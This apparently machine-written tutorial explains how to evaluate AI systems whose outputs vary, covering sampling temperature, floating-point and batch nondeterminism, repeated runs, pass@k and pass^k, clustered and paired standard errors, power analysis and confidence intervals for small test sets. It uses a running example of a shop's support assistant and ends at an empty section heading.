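# Evaluating AI systems whose outputs vary: repeated runs, data slices and real users

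## Why the same input gives different outputs, and what an evaluation estimates

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and scoring the results. One try per task is enough for most software, because the same input gives the same output until somebody changes the code. But a system that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece) can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong five minutes later, even if its developers have changed nothing. A test score is therefore an estimate, and people who quote one often don't say what it estimates.

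Suppose a shop tests its AI support assistant with a message from a customer who has paid twice for an order and wants the second payment back. The assistant passes if it looks up the order before doing anything else. It passes on the first try, but on the second, with the same message and settings, it hands the case straight to a human colleague and fails. The shop's staff also read a month of real conversations and find that customers who write in Polish get a bad answer about four times in ten, compared with one in ten for customers who write in English.

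Some vocabulary, using the shop:

- The test item is a *task*: a question, prompt or assignment with a way to score the result. The *grader* is whatever does the scoring: a program, a person or another language model.
- Each attempt at the task is a *run*. People also use the word for one pass over a whole test set.
- The Polish conversations are a *slice*, meaning a subset of tasks or conversations that share some property, such as a language, a risk category or a user group.
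- The test is *offline evaluation*, which uses fixed or simulated inputs and no live users. The staff's reading of real conversations is *online evaluation*: measurement on live use, by experiment or by observation.

### How a model picks a token, and what temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

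$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting of the system. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy support agent with four possible next tokens, one for each action it could take. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the probabilities come out as follows:

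| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The logits are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option, and a high one spreads it out. If a run passes only when it looks up the order, then at temperature 1, one of two runs passes and the other fails 46% of the time (2 × 0.637 × 0.363). Even at temperature 0.5, this happens 23% of the time.

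One different token also changes what comes after it, since the model computes each new set of logits from all the text so far. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which returns different information for the model to read.

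The obvious fix is to set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time ("greedy decoding"). Because this removes the random draw, many evaluators run each task only once.

Some commercial models no longer offer this option. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), any non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the parameter can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that the model accepts a temperature only when the developer has turned reasoning off. Outputs still vary on models that allow temperature 0.

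### Why temperature 0 doesn't give the same answer twice

The best explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay of September 2025. It goes in three steps.

1. The result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Computers do this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250. In ordinary computer arithmetic (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The essay includes a script that shuffles eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and gets 102 different totals.
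2. The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. A graphics processor (GPU) spreads the work over many cores. In a large batch there is enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software cuts single sums into pieces and adds up the pieces at the end. That changes the grouping, and with it the rounding.
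3. The batch size depends on other people's traffic. A server bundles whatever requests happen to be waiting, so the last digits of one customer's logits depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the older, still common explanation that a language model's outputs vary because the GPU's cores finish in a varying order and their results are added in that order. Generating text doesn't need any operation that works this way. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data returns the same bits every time. The whole server would also repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

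Differences in the last digits matter only when two tokens nearly tie for first place. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often such differences change the top token in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They processed the same texts first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. It changed at 62, all of them among the 1,405 positions where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, which fits the batch explanation and is hard to reconcile with the race between cores.

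The number format makes a large difference. In a separate comparison on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in bfloat16 (a coarse 16-bit format common in deployed systems), 45 in the finer float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. They also found that the effect of batching varied with text length. Batching had no effect on the leading logits with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it shifted the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions. A team that checked only 512-token texts would therefore miss the problem.

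A single answer can run to a thousand tokens, so even one changed token per hundred or per five hundred can alter it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

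This makes processing slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the lab's improved deterministic version. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such kernels. Customers of a hosted model still get them only if the provider chooses to run them.

### How far rounding moves a score

Most of the 80 Feynman texts would presumably get the same mark from any grader. That is less likely with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and coding tests. They used 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of GPU,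 two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation" understates this, because the best and worst of 12 scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must be at least 17 points apart.

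The 9-point figure may not apply to other tests or models. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between set-ups. The two models in the study that don't reason at length had standard deviations under 2 points on AIME. All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

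Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding adds noise when the temperature is above 0. This is plausible because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, but the evidence that it affects scores is weaker. On MATH500, bfloat16 gave the largest differences between set-ups for all four models, but never more than about 0.6 points. On AIME, with 64 runs per set-up, the DeepSeek model above varied more in 32-bit arithmetic (0.74 points) than in bfloat16 (0.37). Ordinary sampling randomness most likely hid the effect of rounding.

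Batch-invariant kernels don't remove differences between types of GPU, because each type splits the sums differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed a single order of additions for all types. The model layers they rewrote then produced bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA hardware.

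### What else varies from run to run

Agents' results also flip between pass and fail at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks did so across two equivalent runs. Rounding is only one possible cause, since an agent test has many more components that can vary.

- The text that reaches the model. The system assembles it for each request from instructions, memory, search results and so on, so the same customer message can arrive inside a different prompt.
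- Tools and the environment. Databases, web pages and clocks change between runs. Resetting them helps, but it leaves plenty of variation: in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which restores the same starting state before every run, one model's score on one office task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.
- Time limits and computing resources. A slow tool call can hit a timeout and send the agent down another path. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for coding agents, between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. Sometimes tasks drop out altogether. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, because of infrastructure trouble.
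- Simulated users. Many conversation tests have a second language model play the customer, and that model's replies vary for all the same reasons.
- Graders. A language model that scores the same transcript twice can give two verdicts.

How much the grader adds to the variation depends on the test. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, had its grader score the same transcripts three times. The success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Repeating everything, with a fresh agent and a fresh simulated user, gave 1.21 and 0.70, so regrading alone produced about as much variation as repeating everything. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, formal checks of whether the agent had finished the job accounted for 60.5% of the variation in the overall score across five runs, and two other parts of the score accounted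 for about 34%.

### Determinism would fix one sample

If engineers removed all of this variation, every run of a task would give the same result. Cooper and colleagues note that software teams need identical outputs to tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise, and that regulated industries must be able to replay an exact response for an audit.

It would do much less for someone who wants to know how often the system fails. The toy agent looks up the order 64% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, with perfect determinism, it looks up the order every time, because that is the top-scoring token. The test then passes on every repeat, while customers using the product at temperature 1 get some other action more than a third of the time. The deterministic run is one sample from the distribution that users face, and repeating it adds no information.

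Users also don't all type the same message. A reworded request is a new input with its own fixed answer, and nothing guarantees that the two answers agree. The change can be tiny. The prompt template of one model that Cooper and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output on up to 37.6% of prompts. (That counts any difference in the text. How many answers went from right to wrong is a separate question, and probably a much smaller number.)

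Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although their subject is reproducibility. They first recommend sampling at a temperature above 0, running each task several times, and reporting the average with error bars. For people who can run each task only once, they recommend greedy decoding in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Three quantities that a score can estimate

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run of task $i$ succeeds. The shop has a test set of 100 customer messages, and its assistant passes 80 of them when each is run once. That 80% could mean any of three things.

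- The score on this test set: the average of $p_i$ over these 100 messages. One pass gives a noisy reading of it, and more runs of the same messages bring the reading as close to the true value as anyone cares to pay for.
- The score on the wider population of such tasks: the average of $p_i$ over all the messages that the 100 are meant to represent. Here more runs soon stop helping, because the 100 messages might just be easier or harder than most. The shop needs more messages.
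- The rate of failure in real use: the share of actual conversations in which the assistant lets a customer down. This depends on what customers really send and how they word it, on the settings and tools of the live product, and on what counts as a failure to the customer, who has never seen the grader's rules.

An evaluation can estimate different quantities, which are easy to confuse. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) defines an agent's true quality as the expected value of its observed score, and treats variation from task choice, token sampling and the environment as noise around it. The target is therefore the agent's performance on the wider population of tasks. Someone who only wants to know how the agent performs on these 100 messages would leave task choice out of the noise, and would get a smaller error bar from the same data.

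A precise score on a test set can also be a poor guide to anything beyond it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit, that about 30% of the tasks in the coding test SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a problem that repeated runs would not fix.

Test scores can also differ from live performance when none of the tasks are broken. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of English messages and 60% of Polish ones, both in testing and in real use. If the 100 test messages are half English and half Polish, the expected score is 75%. If 90% of real messages are in English, the live success rate is 87%. A test set with that same mix would have an expected score of 87%, but it would include only ten Polish messages from which to detect that the assistant fails four times as often in Polish as in English.

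The quantity the shop needs depends on what it wants to claim. The test-set score is enough to claim that the new version beat the old one on these 100 messages. To claim that the new version is better at refunds, the shop needs an estimate for the wider population. A claim that fewer customers will complain after the launch is about real use, and an offline test can support it only to the extent that somebody has shown that its results hold in real use.

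## The statistics of repeated runs

Suppose the shop draws its 100 test messages at random from a large pool of old ones. The assistant succeeds with probability 0.9 on each message in the easy half of the pool and 0.3 on each message in the hard half, so its success rate over the whole pool is 60%. The shop sees only passes and failures, and it wants to know how far the test score is likely to be from the true 60%.

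### Where the error in a score comes from

Let $M$ be the number of tasks and $N$ the number of runs of each task. The score is the average of all $M \times N$ results, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. It can be off because of chance, both in the runs and in which tasks were sampled.

A result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for an easy message and 0.21 for a hard one. The mean within-task variance, $w$, is therefore 0.15. Averaging $N$ independent runs of each task divides this variance by $N$, and averaging over $M$ tasks divides it again by $M$. Random variation between runs thus contributes $w/(MN)$ to the variance of the overall average.

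Sampling the tasks adds its own error. The 100 messages might include 56 easy ones instead of 50, and then even a million runs of each would give a score of 63.6% instead of 60%. The between-task variance, $\tau^2$, measures how much the true success rates differ. Here every rate is 0.3 away from the average, so $\tau^2 = 0.3^2 = 0.09$. Averaging over $M$ tasks divides this variance by $M$, but running the same tasks again does not reduce it.

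The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + w/N}{M}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, both derive the formula. For the shop, in percentage points:

| Runs per message | Error as an estimate for the whole pool | Error as an estimate for these 100 messages | Error if every run counts as a separate task |
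| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

More runs shrink only the $w/N$ term, so the error for the whole pool never falls below 3.0 points. The score on these 100 messages alone has no error from sampling tasks, so the $\tau^2$ term drops out and the error approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

The last column shows the common mistake of treating 500 results from 100 messages as 500 independent observations. The textbook formula then gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for the whole pool and too large for the fixed test set. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that the pooled formula gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure for the population was 7.3.

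The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" (the fixed test set) and "generalized accuracy" (the wider population) in *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its publication AI 800-3. NIST compared methods on data from 22 models and three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual calculation gave wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully announce that model A beat model B on a test, but a buyer would have weak grounds to expect A to do better on new questions of the same kind.

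### Estimating the error from real results

The values of $\tau^2$ and $w$ are unknown in advance, but the error for the wider population is easy to estimate. It is the standard deviation of the $M$ per-task averages divided by $\sqrt{M}$. The spread of these averages already includes chance variation from both the choice of tasks and the runs. Estimating the error for the fixed test set requires at least two runs per task. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed pass rate of task $i$, the estimated variance is $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(N-1)$.

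One run per task can't separate the two kinds of luck. For pass/fail scores, $\tau^2 + w$ always equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean success rate. (In the example, 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.6 × 0.4.) Two tests with the same mean therefore have the same standard error at $N=1$, even if the total splits differently between $\tau^2$ and $w$. NIST found such a pair in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more.

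The formulas assume that runs are independent. If the shop runs all 100 messages in one session and a database is slow that afternoon, many results go wrong together, and the formulas underestimate the error. Spreading the runs over several days helps.

### More runs or more tasks

With a budget of 500 runs, the shop could run 100 messages five times each, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points over the pool, or 500 different messages once each, which gives 2.2 points. If new tasks cost the same as repeats, they always reduce the standard error more. New tasks usually cost more, though, because somebody has to write each one and a way to score it, while a repeat needs only computing time.

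Miller advises repeating each question until $w/N$ is small compared with $\tau^2$, and then stopping. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For the shop, two runs cut the variance by 31%, and the limit is 62.5%. These figures apply to estimates for the wider population. Someone who wants the score on the fixed test set, or who is comparing two versions of a system, has reason to keep adding runs well beyond that point.

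On multiple-choice tests where the model answers straight away, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option. This removes the within-task variance without repeated runs. It doesn't work for models that reason before they answer, or for agents.

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of the run-to-run variation, but Miller advises against doing it for this purpose. Suppose the shop's tasks were yes/no questions that the model answers with one token. At temperature 0, the model would always pass the questions with a success rate of 0.9 and always fail those with a rate of 0.3. The expected score would fall from 60% to 50%, so the shop would be estimating the wrong number. The between-task variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, giving a standard error of 5.0 points, slightly larger than that from one ordinary run per question.

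### pass@k and pass^k

The mean over all runs estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It does not show whether the failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated in a few. That distribution does affect pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. For one task with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. The score on a test set is the average over its tasks.

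Compare the shop's assistant with one that succeeds on every message with probability 0.6:

| | Half 0.9, half 0.3 | All 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| pass^4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The assistants have the same mean, but pass@k and pass^k rank them in opposite orders. In general, among systems with the same mean, the one with equal success rates on all tasks has the highest pass@k and the lowest pass^k. Retries help it most because it has some chance of succeeding at every task, but it isn't reliable on any of them.

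To estimate these quantities, run each task $N \ge k$ times and count the successes $c$. The unbiased estimators are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $N$. Milletarì and Kundu credit the formula for pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and the one for pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that talk to users and call tools. Each formula goes through every possible group of $k$ runs. The first gives the share of groups with at least one success, and the second gives the share with nothing but successes.

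If a message passes four runs out of five, only one of the five ways to choose four runs leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.2. Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power instead gives $0.8^4 = 0.41$, and this method overestimates on average. For a task with a true success rate of 0.6, its average estimate from five runs is 0.23, when the correct value is 0.13. Averaging the pass rates over all tasks before applying the power is also wrong, because it discards the differences between tasks that the measure is meant to capture.

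These measures are noisier or less noisy than the mean, depending on the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the pass^k estimator for one task:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \Big(\sum_{r=0}^{k} h_r\,p^{2k-r}\Big) - p^{2k}$$

Here $h_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of $k$ runs have exactly $r$ runs in common, which is $\binom{N-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}$ divided by $\binom{N}{k}$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ gives the variance for pass@k. With five runs of each of the shop's 100 messages, the standard error for the whole pool is 4.4 points for pass^4, 2.8 for pass@4 and 3.5 for the mean. As a rule of thumb, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends $2k$ to $4k$ runs per task for pass@k, or 8 to 16 for pass@4, based on a worst-case calculation. That calculation accounts for random variation in the runs but not in the draw of tasks.

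Which measure a team should use depends on what happens to the output:

- pass@1 fits a product in which the user gets one answer and acts on it. The shop's assistant is like this, and so are most chat products.
- pass@k fits a product that can make several attempts and recognise a good one. A coding agent can write four patches and keep whichever passes the project's tests, and a designer can choose from four drafts. If nothing and nobody can pick out the good attempt, pass@k describes a success that users never get.
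- pass^k fits a job that comes up again and again and has to go right each time, such as a nightly report or the same type of refund.

A pass^4 of 0.33 means that, on average across tasks, four attempts at the same task all succeed about a third of the time. It isn't the chance that four customers in a row will all get good service. If four customers bring four random messages from the pool, that chance is $0.6^4$, or 0.13, for both assistants in the table.

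Milletarì and Kundu used all three measures on Thinkingbox, a test of agents in five business settings with about 100 tasks each. They compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, with a version given further training by trial and error. The trained version had a higher mean pass rate in every setting, by between 4 points in retail and 15 in banking support. But the difference in pass@5 wasn't statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. pass^k rose more noticeably. Training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do some of the time. The new version would therefore help a team a lot if it gives the agent one attempt, but hardly at all if it allows twenty. Even in banking support, where the average gain was largest, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

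Readers can seldom interpret published results this way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) complain in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends against using pass@k to rank models. It proposes estimating the underlying success rates with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, and adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. On four mathematics competitions, this gave stable rankings with far fewer runs than pass@k did, which is a good reason not to use pass@k to decide which model is better overall. With a flat prior and equal numbers of runs, though, the method ranks models exactly as the plain mean does. It also can't replace pass@k or pass^k for a team that wants to know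 how much retries would help or how often a repeated job would go wrong.

### Tasks that come in groups

Test sets often contain groups of related tasks, such as ten questions about one text or one question in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the text will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so those ten questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose the shop's 100 messages are 25 situations, each worded four ways, and that all four wordings of a situation are equally hard. The shop has then drawn only 25 times from the pool, so the between-task part of the variance is 0.09/25 instead of 0.09/100. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 7.1 with one run and from 3.5 to 6.2 with five. More runs cannot bring it below 6.0.

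In practice, related tasks are somewhere between identical and unrelated. The clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences, lets the data decide:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall mean, and $c$ runs over the groups. The formula sums the deviations within each group before squaring them. If scores in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, their deviations reinforce one another and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

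Miller applied this correction to results of Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed (0.46 to 0.51). The size of the correction is hard to guess beforehand, so it makes sense to calculate it whenever tasks share a source.

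Repeated runs on the same message also form a cluster. Putting all 500 of the shop's results into this formula, with each message as a group, gives the same answer as using the 100 message averages.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Usually the shop wants to know whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one. Suppose the new version has a success rate of 0.4 on the hard messages, up from 0.3, and does just as well as the old one on the easy messages. Its true mean success rate is then 65%, an improvement of 5 points.

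If all the shop has is two published scores with their standard errors, it can only combine them as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. With five runs per message, that gives 4.6 points, nearly as large as the improvement. But if both versions answered the same messages, the shop can subtract the scores message by message and calculate the standard error of those differences. A test set with too many hard messages drags both versions down, and the subtraction removes most of that shared bad luck. In general,

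$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

so pairing helps whenever the two versions tend to find the same tasks easy. Miller calls it a "free" reduction, since it needs no additional data. The effect for the shop, in points:

| Runs per message and version | Unpaired | Paired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.9 | 0.5 |

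Pairing makes a modest difference with one run per task and a large difference with many. With one run, most of the error comes from random variation between runs, which the two versions don't share. The shop had little to gain beyond about five runs when estimating a single score over the whole pool. When it compares two similar versions, however, each further run still reduces the error by a useful amount, because pairing removes almost all the between-task variance.

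Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, which is a poor test. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, points out that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error in each direction. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so it makes differences look too certain. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide, but requiring that two of these intervals not overlap is too strict. When they just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A confidence interval for the paired difference between the models avoids both problems.

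None of this removes bias in the grader. If a language model grader gives long answers higher scores and the new version writes longer ones, more runs will only make a false difference look more certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that high agreement with human graders does not protect against false positives. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, false positives were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the outputs, using their grades to estimate the model grader's bias, and correcting the results.

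### How many runs a comparison needs

Power analysis answers this before anyone spends money on runs. The shop chooses the smallest difference it wants to detect, $\delta$, the risk it accepts of seeing a difference where there is none (usually 5%), and the chance it wants of detecting a real one (usually 80%). It also needs three variances: the mean within-task variances of the two versions, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and $\omega^2$, the variance across tasks of the true difference between the versions. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks:

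$$M = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + w_A/N_A + w_B/N_B)}{\delta^2}$$

With the usual choices, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, so the squared factor is 7.85. If the test set already exists and both versions get the same number of runs, the formula can be solved for $N$:

$$N = \frac{w_A + w_B}{M\delta^2/7.85 - \omega^2}$$

For the shop, $w_A$ is 0.15, $w_B$ is 0.165 and $\omega^2$ is 0.0025. To detect the 5-point improvement with 100 messages, the shop needs to run each message 11 times with each version, for a total of 2,200 runs. With a single run of each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Many teams that test a new prompt with one pass over 100 examples have a similar limit, and most of the improvements they are looking for are much smaller than that.

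The denominator can also be zero or negative, and then no number of runs is enough. Suppose a different new version raises the success rate on hard messages from 0.3 to 0.55 but lowers it on easy ones from 0.9 to 0.75. The mean is again 65%, but $\omega^2$ is now 0.04. The shop can't detect this improvement across the pool with 100 messages, because it needs at least 126 even with unlimited runs. With 200 messages, it needs 16 runs of each. If it only wants to know which version is better on the 100 messages it has, it can leave out $\omega^2$, and 12 runs of each are enough.

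Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions if there is no within-task variance and $\omega^2$ is 1/9, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In his second example, with 198 questions and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5. The least reliable part of every such calculation is the variances it uses, which have to come from earlier data with several runs per task. Experiments that repeat identical runs show how much these variances differ between systems.

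### The dispute over small test sets

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. The central limit theorem justifies this interval because it shows that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the single results, as long as their variance is finite. Miller bases all his recommendations on this theorem. He considers bootstrapping, in which a program redraws the data at random thousands of times to see how much the average varies, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

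Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, object that we can no longer safely assume a test has many items. Tests of advanced abilities are expensive to write, so they tend to be small. The paper mentions one with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 competition problems. Large collections often consist of small parts that should be scored separately.

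When a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the 95% interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. When the score is just below perfect, the interval can extend past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both errors among six models on a 20-question tool-use test.

To measure how often this matters, they simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 test results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. On small tests, intervals from the central limit theorem and the bootstrap contained it much less often than their stated confidence level implies, while two other methods did well at every size.

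One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2M} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M} + \frac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{M}}$$

The Wilson interval pulls the estimate towards 50% and never has zero width. A Bayesian interval can assume at first that all success rates are equally likely, then update on the results. After 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a 95% interval with a lower limit of about 84%.

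If a model's true success rate is 90% and a test has 20 questions, the standard "95%" interval contains the true rate 88% of the time. This is mainly because the model gets a perfect score in one test out of eight, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 96% of the time. For the shop's 60 passes out of 100, the choice hardly matters, since the standard interval is 50.4–69.6% and the Wilson interval is 50.2–69.1%. It matters again when the success rate is near 100%. For 98 passes out of 100, the standard interval is 95.3–100.7% and the Wilson interval is 93.0–99.4%.

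Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups of five. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals that contained the true value at the stated rate for every sample size. The Bayesian intervals also did best when the researchers compared two AI models on the same questions.

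These comparisons somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the simulated success rates came from the same distribution that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those from the central limit theorem. The Wilson interval assumes no such distribution and also did well, so the results are stronger evidence that small tests can be analysed properly than that the analysis must be Bayesian.

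Arawjo's later simulations, with 15 to 100 items, support this reading. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and warns against the bootstrap, which was overconfident in nearly all settings. For paired comparisons, the method of Bowyer and colleagues did worse than Bonett and Price's interval, which slightly modifies the textbook formula by adding one imaginary task that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes. This interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and it ran much faster. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 guesses from its starting assumptions and keeps those that fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as the data grow.

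The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller claims the central limit theorem holds for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. For pass/fail results on a few dozen or a hundred tasks, Bowyer and colleagues are right to object, and the fix takes one line of code. The method for repeated runs is less settled. The Wilson formula requires one pass or fail per task, but five runs give fractions such as 0.6. Arawjo's software includes versions for several runs, but the paper leaves their validation to future work.

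### Hierarchical models

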